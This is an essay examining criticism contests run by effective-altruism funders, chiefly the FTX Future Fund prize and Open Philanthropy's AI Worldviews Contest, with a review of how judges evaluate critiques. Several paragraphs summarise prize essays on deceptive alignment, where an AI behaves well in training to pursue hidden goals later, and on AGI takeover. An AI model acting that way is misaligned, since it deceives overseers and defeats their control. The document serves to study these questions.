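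The forecasters would also see only entries that had many upvotes or that somebody had nominated. Geoffrey Miller defended the use of votes because many specialists read the EA Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and their comments would expose obvious mistakes. Raveh objected that the specialists on those sites already shared the Fund's views or were even more worried about AI. Another commenter, Finngoeslong, pointed to a recent Open Philanthropy competition in which half the winners had received almost no upvotes. Open Philanthropy had found them because it had committed to reading every entry, which the Future Fund had said it would not do.

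The scores listed on the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) give Raveh's worry some support. In early November, one of the announcement's authors posted three essays that outsiders had submitted from elsewhere. They have 3, 10 and 19 points, while the highest-scoring entry has 111. The outsiders' essays may simply have been weaker, and some of the votes came later. The top entry, Froolow's "'Dissolving' AI Risk", argued that the danger was probably lower than people thought, which also counts against the idea that the forum's readers would vote down any sceptic.

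Another difficulty is that the forecasters might have started with a low probability. The Fund's example of a deserving entrant was someone who had sufficiently shifted the forecasters' own probabilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft dates to June to October 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The prize question was broader and assumed that AGI had arrived, so forecasters might have given it a higher number. But a juror who started at 1 percent could not have dropped from 15 to 7 percent. A sceptical essay might have failed to shift such a juror because the juror already agreed with it, and the Fund didn't explain in its announcement what the jury should do then. On this reading of the rules, the sceptics, who had the most reason to want a second opinion, might have gained the least from it.

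David Thorstad suggested the simpler remedy of putting someone less worried about AI on the main panel, perhaps one of the superforecasters. That person would have had a say over the largest prizes, whereas the jury could offer only consolation awards. Raveh doubted that forecasters would be much use in either role, because good judgement in one field may not carry over to another where they lack expertise. The Fund had partly conceded this point, saying that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-term events and describing them as a lay jury.

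The nearest thing to a trial of such a jury is a review that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Good Judgment for $231,000. Superforecasters examined Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and gave their own probabilities for its premises, for the arrival of AGI and for a resulting catastrophe. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* links to their individual reviews and to summaries of their comments. So forecasters can give reasons for their verdicts on this subject, which the Future Fund had declined to promise for its own. But these forecasters were reviewing one report for the organisation that employed its author, with no competing essays to rank and no power to require a payment.

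### What the prize left out

Michael Dickens liked the prize but noticed a gap between its stated aim and its rules. The Fund had said it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI, but an entrant could prove this without changing any of the three probabilities. Dickens also thought other arguments could change the Fund's priorities more easily. Convincing the Fund to cut its risk estimate from 15 percent to 1.5 percent would be very hard, but an entrant might well convince it that making AI safe would cost ten times as much as it believed. Either change would make work on AI a tenth as cost-effective.

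Beckstead answered that the prize was an experiment, and that the Fund had wanted to start with something it could communicate and judge fairly cleanly. GiveWell gave much the same reason for its narrow scope. Some of the excluded arguments could perhaps have won $50,000, since the Fund offered those prizes for whatever most informed its "overall perspective on these issues", but they couldn't have won the large sums. A commenter called philgoetz, who thought the whole field of AI safety rested on a bad philosophical tradition, complained that the Fund "just wants help tweaking its Gantt chart". The prize therefore paid very well for critiques that could have cost the Fund's favourite projects their money, as long as the critic accepted the Fund's way of thinking about the future.

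The Fund wouldn't reward essays it considered harmful to publish, and it warned against concrete proposals for building AGI. Grant Fleming thought these rules could penalise one of the better arguments for AGI arriving late, that researchers were ignoring some critical component. To make that argument convincingly, an entrant would have to name the component, and the Fund might then refuse to pay.

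A writer called nostalgebraist explained why sceptical experts might stay away. Beckstead relied heavily on reports from Open Philanthropy, which had already paid outside experts to review them. Three academic economists had reviewed the final version of a report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, and two of them thought such growth much less likely than the report's author did. One put the chance at "Like 0% low". The Fund's leaders had evidently not been persuaded, and nostalgebraist wanted to know why before writing anything. Tom Davidson, the report's author, replied that he had published a response to every review and that the reviewers had been more favourable than nostalgebraist implied. His responses explained why he disagreed, but an entrant couldn't learn from them what would persuade Beckstead. People who strongly disagreed with the Fund would have to do more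 work than other entrants and would be less likely to succeed.

Linch thought three months might be enough for people who had already thought of or written a counterargument, but not for anyone who had to discover one. Yonatan Cale worried that entrants might attack arguments the Fund didn't believe, and that if nobody won, the Fund might conclude it had been right.

Beckstead had asked for such objections, and the Fund reserved the right to change the rules during the first two weeks. Leon Lang complained that entrants had to publish on one of three forums, and the final rules let them publish anywhere and submit a form. The deadline, the thresholds and the jury's powers did not change.

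### Bankruptcy before the deadline

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*), when entrants still had six weeks to submit. Fortune reported that the Fund's team had just resigned.

Two days later, Jordan Arel asked on the EA Forum whether another funder would replace the prize money (*Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel, 2022). Arel had spent a couple of weeks researching an entry and had planned to spend five more. Geoffrey Miller, who had also been drafting an essay, replied that the $1.5 million prize had always seemed very unlikely to be won. He thought the smaller prizes had been the realistic incentive, and proposed that a new funder divide $1 million among 13 essays. On 21 November, Open Philanthropy announced its own contest, and it later confirmed that work published since the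 Fund's announcement was eligible.

The prize did produce some work. An entrant called porby, who already had a grant for part-time AI safety research, wrote that the week spent on the entry was taken entirely from other business and that the essay very probably wouldn't have existed without a financial incentive. While looking at another recent prize, porby had seen a reason to withhold information so that a submission would seem more novel, but had published the information anyway.

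It is very unlikely that anyone received a prize. Beckstead told entrants not to expect payment, and the EA Forum's page for the contest lists essays posted as late as 18 December but no announcement of winners. Anyone paid early might have had to return the money. By 2023 some of the Fund's grantees were trying to return theirs before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). The superforecasters had no decisions to review, because the Fund collapsed before it had turned anyone down.

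## Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest: sceptical winners, little change of view

Open Philanthropy kept two of the Future Fund's questions when it opened its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by January 2043, or about the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070. The $225,000 in prize money consisted of two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. These would go to the best entries, whereas the Future Fund had offered set prizes for moving its estimates by given amounts.

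Open Philanthropy (2023) kept the judges anonymous so that entrants wouldn't aim their essays at one person's beliefs. The Future Fund had practically invited entrants to do that by paying for changes to Beckstead's own estimates. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the panel included staff from both its global health and longtermist teams, and it published the range of the panel's views. The judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 percent, and the chance of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070 at roughly 5 to 50 percent. An entrant could therefore disagree with the whole panel in either direction, by arguing for a risk of 1 percent or 90 percent.

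In the first of three rounds, one or two judges graded the essays blind to remove any that weren't good-faith entries. The panel then chose at least 24 finalists in the second round and the six winners in the third. In those two rounds, judges gave each essay up to 10 points for changing their beliefs, weighted at 67 percent, and up to 10 for clarifying the underlying concepts, weighted at 33 percent. Persuasion counted for more, but a very clear essay could do well without persuading the judges of much. An essay with 4 points for changing beliefs and 10 for clarity would score 5.98, while one with 8 and 2 would score 6.02.

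Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) contain the same ban on disparaging the sponsor as GiveWell's rules, again in what looks like boilerplate. Outsiders may have been more affected by the rule that a good-faith entry had to show, to the sponsor's satisfaction, that its author had read and critically engaged with the relevant academic literature. Commenting on the announcement he wrote with Favaloro, Schukraft said he expected most essays to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview. He also worried that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a radically different worldview, because they would be less familiar with how that person wrote and argued.

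### The six winners

One of the two first prizes went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economics writers who compared forecasts of AGI with interest rates. They argued that people have little or no reason to save if they expect AI to make them enormously rich or to kill them, so savings would become scarce and interest rates would rise. In the standard formula, r = ρ + σg, r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people discount the future (partly because they might die), g is economic growth, and σ is how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent a rate of 31 percent. The actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. On this argument, either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or the markets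 were badly wrong and philanthropists should borrow while interest rates were low.

Quintin Pope won the other first prize for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The sharp left turn is a hypothetical leap in an AI's abilities so sudden that safety methods stop working. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope attributed that growth to culture, which lets humans pass on some of what they learn instead of losing it all when they die, as other animals do. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, so even if only one ten-thousandth of the learning survives, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't discard billions of steps of learning every time they adjust a design, so they can't get a similar speedup by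 starting to preserve it. Pope still thought progress could become very fast once AIs contributed to AI research, but expected this to be less abrupt and easier to manage.

Wheaton argued in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that an AI is unlikely to behave well in training only so that it can pursue its own goals later. To do this, it would need long-term goals of its own, an understanding of what its trainers want, and an awareness that it is in training. Wheaton thought the understanding would probably come before the long-term goals, because a language model learns what people want from huge amounts of text before anyone trains it to pursue such goals. Further training can then point it at the goal its trainers intended, so it never acquires a different one to hide. Wheaton treated models that cheat to get more reward as a separate danger and did not cover them.

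The second prizes went to Wheaton and to Zach Freitas-Groff. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) compares the arrival of superhuman AI with past events it might resemble, such as the emergence of a more intelligent species, earlier inventions that seemed threatening, and the growth of corporations and governments. These comparisons imply a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070, depending on how one combines them, with averages between 0.03 and 4 percent. But they also suggest that AGI would eventually control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources that humans now control. Freitas-Groff offered these figures as starting points and thought they provided a non-speculative case for concern.

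Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI trained purely to imitate people would very likely not kill everyone. He reasons that an advanced imitator should imitate people well, and that a program that killed everyone would be an extremely poor imitation, since no human has ever done so. The essay also answers six opposing arguments. Cohen and Hutter (2025) later published an updated version, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, in AI Magazine.

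The other third prize went to Alex Bates, who had won the largest award in the 2022 EA contest and an honourable mention from GiveWell. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates wrote for the Future Fund's prize, estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 1.6 percent. Bates thought even this figure could mislead, because a catastrophe requires several things to happen in sequence and people's estimates for each differ enormously. For example, if there are ten equally likely scenarios, nine with a 1 percent risk and one with a 50 percent risk, the average is 5.9 percent, even though there is a nine in ten chance that the risk is only 1 percent.

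These winners are the strongest evidence from any contest against the simple charge that sponsors reward agreement. All six gave Open Philanthropy reasons to worry less about AI or to expect AGI later, though Freitas-Groff's figures point both ways. A judge who adopted Bates's 1.6 percent would have had to cut even the panel's lowest estimate of the risk by about two thirds, which would have made one of the funder's main causes look much weaker. Judges from the global health team may have found this easier to accept, because their own programmes compete with AI for money, but the panel also included longtermist judges.

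### "A ton"

When Chris Leong asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that the staff had no single view, and that even the judges' views hadn't collectively moved "a ton". He added that they had been looking for the best challenges to their worldview, so it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical than they were.

A small change of view doesn't show that the judges were closed-minded. Suppose a judge puts the risk at 20 percent, reads Bates's essay, and gives its estimate of 1.6 percent a tenth of the weight and the old estimate the rest. The judge's new estimate is about 18 percent. That is a lot of influence for one essay on a subject the judge may have studied for years, but it is still a small change. Schukraft's answer is also consistent with one judge changing their view a great deal while the others kept theirs.

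Open Philanthropy's failure to explain more is harder to defend. Schukraft wrote in the announcement that the judges had found some arguments in the winning essays much more compelling than others, and had liked some entries for clearly stating a conclusion the judges rejected, but he didn't say which. Readers therefore can't tell whether Pope won $50,000 for changing a judge's mind or for giving the judge something clear to disagree with. Another commenter, ShayBenMoshe, asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind in the ways the rules described, and got no answer in the thread. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose essay on the 2022 contest had won a small prize, thought most of the entrants' and judges' considerable effort would be wasted because almost nobody would know what to do with the results.

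Several readers thought that others had already refuted some of the winning essays. The essay on interest rates surprised them most, as Mowshowitz had answered it months earlier. Daniel_Eth thought it was obvious without looking at interest rates that markets didn't expect AGI soon, and couldn't see what the judges had learned. Ted Sanders replied that "refuted" was too strong, because investors with a lot of money at stake might be wrong about AGI, but their opinion is still some evidence.

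Much of this criticism doesn't affect the essay's main argument, because Chow and colleagues had allowed that the markets might be wrong. Matthew Barnett raised a more serious objection, that news of transformative AI might not push interest rates up. If people expected to live much longer or feared being left behind by the newly rich, they might save more, which would push rates down. In that case, low rates would be weak evidence of when investors expect AGI, and we would no longer have to conclude that either AGI is far off or the markets are wrong.

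Bates's headline figure of 1.6 percent depends heavily on how one averages different people's forecasts. Bates converted the probabilities to odds and took their geometric mean, which gives optimists more influence than an ordinary average does. For forecasts of 1 percent and 50 percent, the ordinary average is 25.5 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent. Zach Stein-Perlman thought Bates should have used the ordinary average, which would have made the headline figure 9.7 percent. That is well within the panel's range, while 1.6 percent is below all of it. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean because it has performed best on past forecasts, but thought Bates was wrong to treat the steps towards catastrophe as independent. Someone pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about the others too, so Sevilla would have calculated each person's overall risk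 first and then combined those figures.

Max H objected that Pope had attacked a weak version of the sharp left turn. He thought the real worry was systems at or above human level, which could deceive people after only a modest improvement, however they became that capable. Pope answered that half of the essay was about sudden gains at that level. The judges may well have read these exchanges and still preferred the winning essays, but they didn't say what they thought of the replies.

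### The essays that expected worse or sooner

No winner argued that Open Philanthropy was underestimating the danger, or that AGI would come sooner than the panel thought. Schukraft's explanation doesn't fully account for this, because an essay arguing for a 90 percent chance of catastrophe would also have challenged judges whose estimates went no higher than about 50 percent.

Some people did enter such essays. The EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) lists 19 of the 135 entries, and five have titles that suggest a high risk, including "P(doom|AGI) is high" and "Pessimism about AI Safety". None of the five won. If about a quarter of all entries were of this kind, picking six winners at random would have excluded them all about one time in six, so their absence is only weak evidence of bias. The list may also not be representative, since it relies on users to tag posts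 and includes only one winner. Four of the five have 13 points or fewer, so the forum's readers didn't rate them highly, although those readers are not neutral judges.

Very sceptical essays also lost. One that Sanders posted, which has 98 points, put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* used evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that AGI with goals different from ours would more likely cooperate with us or avoid us than wipe us out. The panel could have rewarded more reassuring essays than it did, which is some evidence that it didn't simply favour reassurance.

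Essays on AGI timing did badly, whether they argued for earlier or later dates. Sanders pointed out that five of the six winners had written about risk, and was disappointed for everyone who had chosen the timing question, though the rules had never promised an even split. An essay by Marius Hobbhahn, which Manifund's *AI Worldviews* lists among the entries, criticised Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast for making AGI look too distant. It didn't win, but a reader called Muireall picked it out as a thoughtful piece that hadn't had much discussion. Jennifer Lin had won $20,000 in the 2022 contest for a sceptical critique of the same forecast. Two panels' decisions on two essays don't establish a pattern, but the judges' comments on Hobbhahn's essay would be worth seeing.

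Both of the contest's questions asked for a probability, which put entries that doubted anyone could estimate one at a further disadvantage. Even Pope and Cohen, who wrote mainly about how systems learn, gave the judges reasons to adjust their estimates. Matt Beard's losing essay defended empiricism and challenged the assumption that people can work out what future AI will do mostly by reasoning from limited data. One of its targets was Tom Davidson, whose published work Open Philanthropy named as broadly representing the panel's views. Muireall thought such methods deserved more scepticism but found Beard's recommendations vague. An argument like Beard's gives a judge at 20 percent no way to tell whether to move to 10 or to 40, so it was unlikely to earn many of the points for changed beliefs.

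Critics outside the contest have taken a similar position. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* examines whether anything justifies the estimates that people cite in policy debates. It accepts that forecasts may help private decision makers, which would include a foundation choosing its grants. But some of the funder's grantees try to influence policy, and the objection applies when they ask a government to restrict people's freedom because of such estimates.

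### A larger award for an existing grantee

Open Philanthropy gave its largest award, $75,000, to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which hadn't entered. The award was for FRI's report on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters judged human extinction from AI very unlikely. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". He also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants to FRI in December 2022, worth $6.3 million over three years.

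One can see this as a funder supporting its critic. Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for the tournament. The tournament ended in October 2022, two months before Open Philanthropy recommended the grants, so the grants couldn't have affected the forecasts unless the organisers were already hoping for funding. When the results contradicted the funder's view of AI, it publicised them and paid extra. It also kept using the method. In a later call for research proposals, Coefficient Giving named the tournament as an example of how to collect expert forecasts, and the results reportedly helped to inspire Open Philanthropy's decision to fund new benchmarks for AI agents. The tournament had more visible influence than any of the six winning essays.

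The less flattering reading is that the grants made the critic dependent on its funder. FRI wrote up the tournament after the $6.3 million had been recommended, and would presumably want more when the three years ran out. Researchers in that position can please a funder without falsifying anything, by choosing questions it finds useful or describing an awkward result a little more gently. Sven Rone had made this argument about Bankman-Fried's money, and it applies here whether or not anyone at either organisation intends the grants to have this effect.

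Nothing public shows that FRI softened its report, and the low forecasts appeared in it despite the grants. But FRI is an unusual critic because it mainly measures what other people believe, and a funder that relies on probabilities would want those measurements whatever they showed. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* suggests that forecasting keeps receiving tens of millions of dollars a year because it has become part of the culture of effective altruism, a less sinister motive than taming a critic. Funding a critic who rejected forecasting altogether would have been a harder test of the funder's generosity towards critics.

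When the contest opened, Schukraft said Open Philanthropy was also testing its views through a separate project, in which staff were engaging directly with people who disagreed with them about AI risk. This may be the project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a study that brought together 22 forecasters and experts from both sides. If so, Open Philanthropy was relying on one grantee for both the best challenge to its views and the follow-up.

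### The questions in late 2026

Forecasters still disagree widely about the contest's first question, but many more people who follow AI closely now expect early dates. The AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that is right, the panel's 10 to 45 percent for AGI by 2043 was much too low, and so were the estimates in almost every sceptical entry about timing. FRI's own panel expects much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens in this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The AI Futures Project and FRI's panel were forecasting different milestones,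 but that explains only part of the gap of about twenty years between them.

FRI's forecasts are closer to those of the contest's winners, but they come from the kind of forecasters whose record on AI is now in doubt, because experts and superforecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. A judge can reasonably be swayed by an AI forecast from someone with a good record on elections and wars, and still end up further from the truth.

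A sound argument can also stop being relevant. Cohen's essay claimed safety only for systems that purely imitate people. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting results. Developers try to keep such models close to an imitator, and the paper identifies a weakness in that approach. A judge who lowered their estimate of the overall risk because of the prize-winning essay might now have to raise it again, even without finding a mistake in the essay.

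The early arrival of AGI wouldn't refute the interest-rate essay either, but for a different reason. Chow and colleagues argued that either AGI was far off or the markets were wrong. If AGI arrived in 2028, they could say the markets had been wrong, and a funder that had acted on that possibility would have borrowed heavily in 2023. To show that the judges had rewarded a bad argument, a critic would need an objection like Barnett's, that interest rates don't reveal what investors expect.

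The second question, about catastrophe, may never get a clear answer. Suppose AGI arrives without catastrophe. A judge who gave catastrophe a 5 percent chance would have given this safe outcome 95 percent, while a judge at the other end of the panel would have given it 50 percent. The outcome would favour the first judge's estimate by less than two to one.

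## Does judging by the criticised party favour agreeable critiques?

A damaging critique can lose its effect at four stages. Its author may decide not to enter it, or may soften it to please the judges. The judges may pass it over, or the sponsor may award it a prize and then change nothing. Most complaints about the contests concern the judging, but the evidence that judges filter out damaging critiques is weaker than the evidence about who enters. Only GiveWell left a detailed public record of what it did afterwards.

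### Who enters

Some of the selection at this stage was deliberate. GiveWell and the FTX Future Fund asked narrow questions, so critics with other objections could read the rules and decide not to enter.

The EA contest had a much broader remit, so critics who avoided it must have had other reasons. ConcernedEAs, a group of anonymous authors, gave the fullest account of these in *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, part of the long 2023 essay "Doing EA Better". They wrote that people who work in EA depend on a few closely connected funders for their careers, and often on the community for their friends. They believed funders were sincere in saying they welcomed critical applicants. But few unorthodox projects seemed to get money, and the group had heard grantmakers dismiss scientific work because its authors were not "value-aligned" enough. The group concluded that most people with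 a serious criticism would be wise to keep quiet.

The same caution appears in *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, which includes an account by someone with a philosophy PhD who had often criticised parts of the movement and still found it stressful. This person knew many people who doubted longtermism but had decided it wasn't smart to say so, a decision the writer considered rational.

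These accounts are good evidence that fear keeps some critics quiet, but the fear is of funders in general. It existed before the contests and might have kept the same people away from an independent panel. The 2022 contest may have helped a little by accepting anonymous entries. Three of the 31 winning entries were posted under usernames containing "anonymous", and all three criticised how EA organisations, which are possible employers, evaluate charities, run projects or hire people. The ten winning entries about the movement's foundations, including those questioning utilitarianism, all had named authors.

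Some critics stayed anonymous or held back criticism for reasons unrelated to funders. A pseudonymous poster who had written about sexual relationships in the community told ConcernedEAs that decentralising EA wouldn't have persuaded them to use their real name. Another reader was holding back a left-wing critique they had written, partly because people would lump it in with "Doing EA Better" and partly because hostile outsiders use criticism to attack EA. This reader added that people with left-wing objections can just join a left-wing movement.

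The deadline may have mattered too. A commenter on the *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022* argued that criticism written to the judges' timetable is likely to share EA's basic assumptions and adjust details. Michael Nielsen's essay fits that argument, since he had started it before the organisers announced the contest, but Mowshowitz's list of 21 assumptions doesn't, because he wrote it in response to the announcement.

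### How entrants shape their work

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, used an economic model to show that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisors' opinions when firms evaluate performance subjectively. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the reasoning with a boss who wants to know some quantity. An employee who works hard can estimate it more accurately than the boss can. But if nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can check the employee's answer only against the boss's own rough estimate, and so pays more for answers close to it. This rewards careful research, because careful answers tend to be closer to that estimate, but it also rewards finding out what the boss thinks.

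For example, suppose a boss privately believes that a programme is 6 times as good as giving cash, while an employee's research suggests 10. If the employee has guessed the boss's figure, they will earn more by reporting 8. The boss wants the truth and doesn't know that the payment scheme is distorting the employee's report.

Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to avoid incentive pay altogether to keep workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can get workers both to make an effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, subjective evaluation need not produce yes-men, and whether it does depends largely on what is rewarded.

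Under the persuasion criterion, agreeing with the judge earns little. The Future Fund's biggest prizes were for moving its probabilities a long way. But to persuade a judge, an entrant has to start from premises the judge accepts and use the kind of evidence the judge trusts. The best strategy is therefore to dispute the judges' conclusion while adopting their way of thinking. The six winners of Open Philanthropy's contest seem broadly to fit this pattern, since they challenged the funder's conclusions with economic models, probabilities and arguments about how machines learn.

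*Why Yes Men* points out that, in Prendergast's model, a boss should also hide their opinion for as long as possible. The Future Fund instead published Nick Beckstead's probabilities. Publishing them makes sense if the aim is to change someone's mind, and some entrants wanted to know even more about his reasons. But entrants can also see from the probabilities which assumptions to leave alone.

There is some direct evidence that critics soften their work. Sven Rone's disclaimer about not watering down the essay too much suggests some temptation to do so. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* reports that critics fill their writing with unnecessary caveats or disguise their objections as naive questions.

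The judge who read 170 of the 2022 entries, half the total, saw something different. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, the judge worried that the contest had accidentally made people present ordinary disagreements as capital-c Criticisms, so that they sounded more hostile than they were. The judge also found "vast amounts of ressentiment" and many suggestions that would have made EA less distinctive. People trying to please a panel of effective altruists would not have written this way. The judge couldn't see what entrants had cut before submitting, but 170 entries is a much larger sample than the handful of critics who have described softening theirs.

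### How honest judges can still select

A judge can favour narrow critiques without wanting to protect anyone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a judge is 90 percent sure of a basic assumption, such as that donors should compare charities by results per dollar. An entrant presents an argument that is three times as likely to turn up if the assumption is false as if it is true. The judge's odds in favour of the assumption fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the judge is now 75 percent sure of it.

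This assumes that the judge fully trusts the critic's method. The judge might instead think there is only a 20 percent chance that arguments of this kind track the truth, and that otherwise the argument would be equally likely to appear whether its conclusion was true or false. The strength of the argument is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the odds fall to 9 to 1.4 and the judge is still about 86.5 percent sure.

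Suppose another entrant makes an equally strong argument about a detail, such as how quickly a treatment's benefits fade. The judge was undecided about this detail and trusts the method completely.

| Target of the argument | Confidence before | Trust in the method | Confidence after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic assumption | 90% | Full | 75% | 15 points |
| Basic assumption | 90% | 20% | about 86.5% | about 3.5 points |
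| Detail | 50% | Full | 25% | 25 points |

If a judge scores critiques only by how far they change the judge's mind, the critique of the detail scores about seven times as much as the distrusted critique of the assumption. It wins unless the judge also multiplies each change by its importance and thinks the assumption matters more than seven times as much as the detail. The assumption could well matter that much, since a mistake in it could misdirect every grant that depends on it. Vaintrob and colleagues asked judges whether an entry had changed their minds about "something important", but left them to decide how much importance should count. GiveWell gave importance 20 percent of the marks and added these to the marks for other criteria, so even a huge difference in importance could raise an entry's total only modestly.

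The judge in this example isn't being unreasonable. If the assumption deserves 90 percent confidence, most arguments against it are wrong and should have little effect. The 20 percent is more worrying, because people learn which methods to trust partly from the framework that the critic is attacking. Someone used to cost-effectiveness estimates, for example, may give little weight to political theory or history. If the framework is wrong, this distrust may be wrong too, but the critic has only one essay to overcome it.

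Alexander's collection of comments in Astral Codex Ten includes one from a reviewer of *The Anti-Politics Machine*, a book that students of development economics often read. The reviewer explained that development researchers' broad complaints often come from specific failures, such as World Bank projects in Lesotho in the 1970s. Researchers know this background, but it doesn't fit in a forum post, and telling people to read eleven books doesn't work, so a judge from another field sees only a short version that looks vague.

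There is also experimental evidence that careful reviewers mark down very unfamiliar work. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues recruited 142 researchers at a US medical school to evaluate 150 short research proposals about endocrine-related disease. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals.

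To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what share of the possible keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 were new, its share would be half. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for topic, format and the author's record. This estimate used 689 scores of proposals from inside the university, because the researchers lacked the necessary data on other authors. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, those with a little more novelty scored higher.

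Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, and they acknowledged that very novel proposals might actually be worse on average. They could measure the effect of expertise more reliably because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals. Evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. The researchers looked for signs that evaluators were protecting their own interests and found none. They thought that experts notice more faults in work they know well, and that everyone tends to misread ideas from outside the established approach.

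If this carries over to criticism contests, the two effects would hurt different entries. GiveWell's staff would be the strictest judges of corrections to their own spreadsheets, which would hurt narrow critiques. This may partly explain why Alex Bates's review of GiveWell's model earned much less from GiveWell than from the 2022 panel, although that panel was also paying for a second post. The penalty for novelty would hurt unfamiliar arguments, and using outside judges might not help, because the evaluators furthest from a proposal's subject showed no sign of being kinder to novelty than the closest ones. But the medical researchers were scoring plans for new studies, not attacks on their employer or their own beliefs, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a personal stake adds.

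There is less direct evidence about the contests' judges. The winners are hard to interpret without comparing them with the losing entries, though Mowshowitz predicted in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* that the choice of winners would be "an informative experiment". The 2022 panel cast nearly 800 votes on 341 entries, so a typical entry had just over two readers. The organisers were also less confident in comparing different kinds of entry than similar ones, so choosing between a spreadsheet review and an essay on moral theory was one of the least reliable parts of the judging.

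The panel awarded prizes to attacks on CEA and Open Philanthropy, and Schukraft and his fellow judges chose six essays that challenged their funder's view of AI. These choices count against the idea that judges simply favoured conclusions they liked. There is somewhat better evidence that judges struggled to reward unfamiliar kinds of argument, because the 2022 panel often complained that the entries about foundations were abstract or hard to act on, though those complaints may have been fair.

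### What sponsors act on

GiveWell tended to make smaller changes than its critics wanted. Its cut for deworming was about a sixth of the one critics first calculated, and it expected to make less than half the cut proposed for water dispensers. It didn't change its figure for iron fortification.

This could be a sign of self-protection, but critics also have reasons to overstate their results. GiveWell's contest required a change of roughly 10 percent or more, which encouraged entrants to present the largest figure they could defend. The deworming critics later accepted a smaller figure. GiveWell's own red team also lowered the bed net estimates a lot, so its staff were evidently willing to make large cuts, at least when they found the problem themselves.

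Narrow critiques have another advantage at this stage because somebody is in charge of the thing they criticise. A GiveWell researcher can change a number in the deworming model. But no one in effective altruism has the job of revising its moral assumptions, so even a judge who agreed with everything in Nielsen's essay would have had no equivalent correction to make. Fundamental critiques could therefore lead to fewer visible changes even if every judge found them convincing.

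Criticism's effects on GiveWell's calculations are easier to see than its effects on individuals' thinking, because GiveWell publishes its calculations and individuals don't. If the judge who read 170 entries is right that fundamental criticism works slowly and is then forgotten, any list of changes would miss its effects. The 2022 contest seems to have no public record comparable to GiveWell's. There is strong evidence that GiveWell acted on narrow corrections, but almost none about what happened to the other criticism.

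### Which critiques are agreeable?

Both narrow and fundamental critiques can be easy to accept, but Scott Alexander thinks sweeping criticism is the easier kind. In Astral Codex Ten he compared Nuño Sempere's critique of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants with a broader post on EA's blind spots, such as its individualism. He couldn't have predicted Sempere's conclusion before reading, and if Sempere was right, he could name people who would lose status and it was obvious what to do. The broader post reached a conclusion he could predict and threatened nobody in particular. He later stressed that he wasn't accusing EA of inviting vague criticism to escape specific criticism.

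ConcernedEAs think the unwelcome critiques are the "deep" ones. ConcernedEAs say shallow critiques propose technical adjustments in the movement's own language, such as rating some programme 12 percent higher. Deep critiques suggest that a fundamental practice is wrong, which implies that people may have wasted years on it. They may also sound like an outsider wrote them, rest on different politics, or criticise prominent people.

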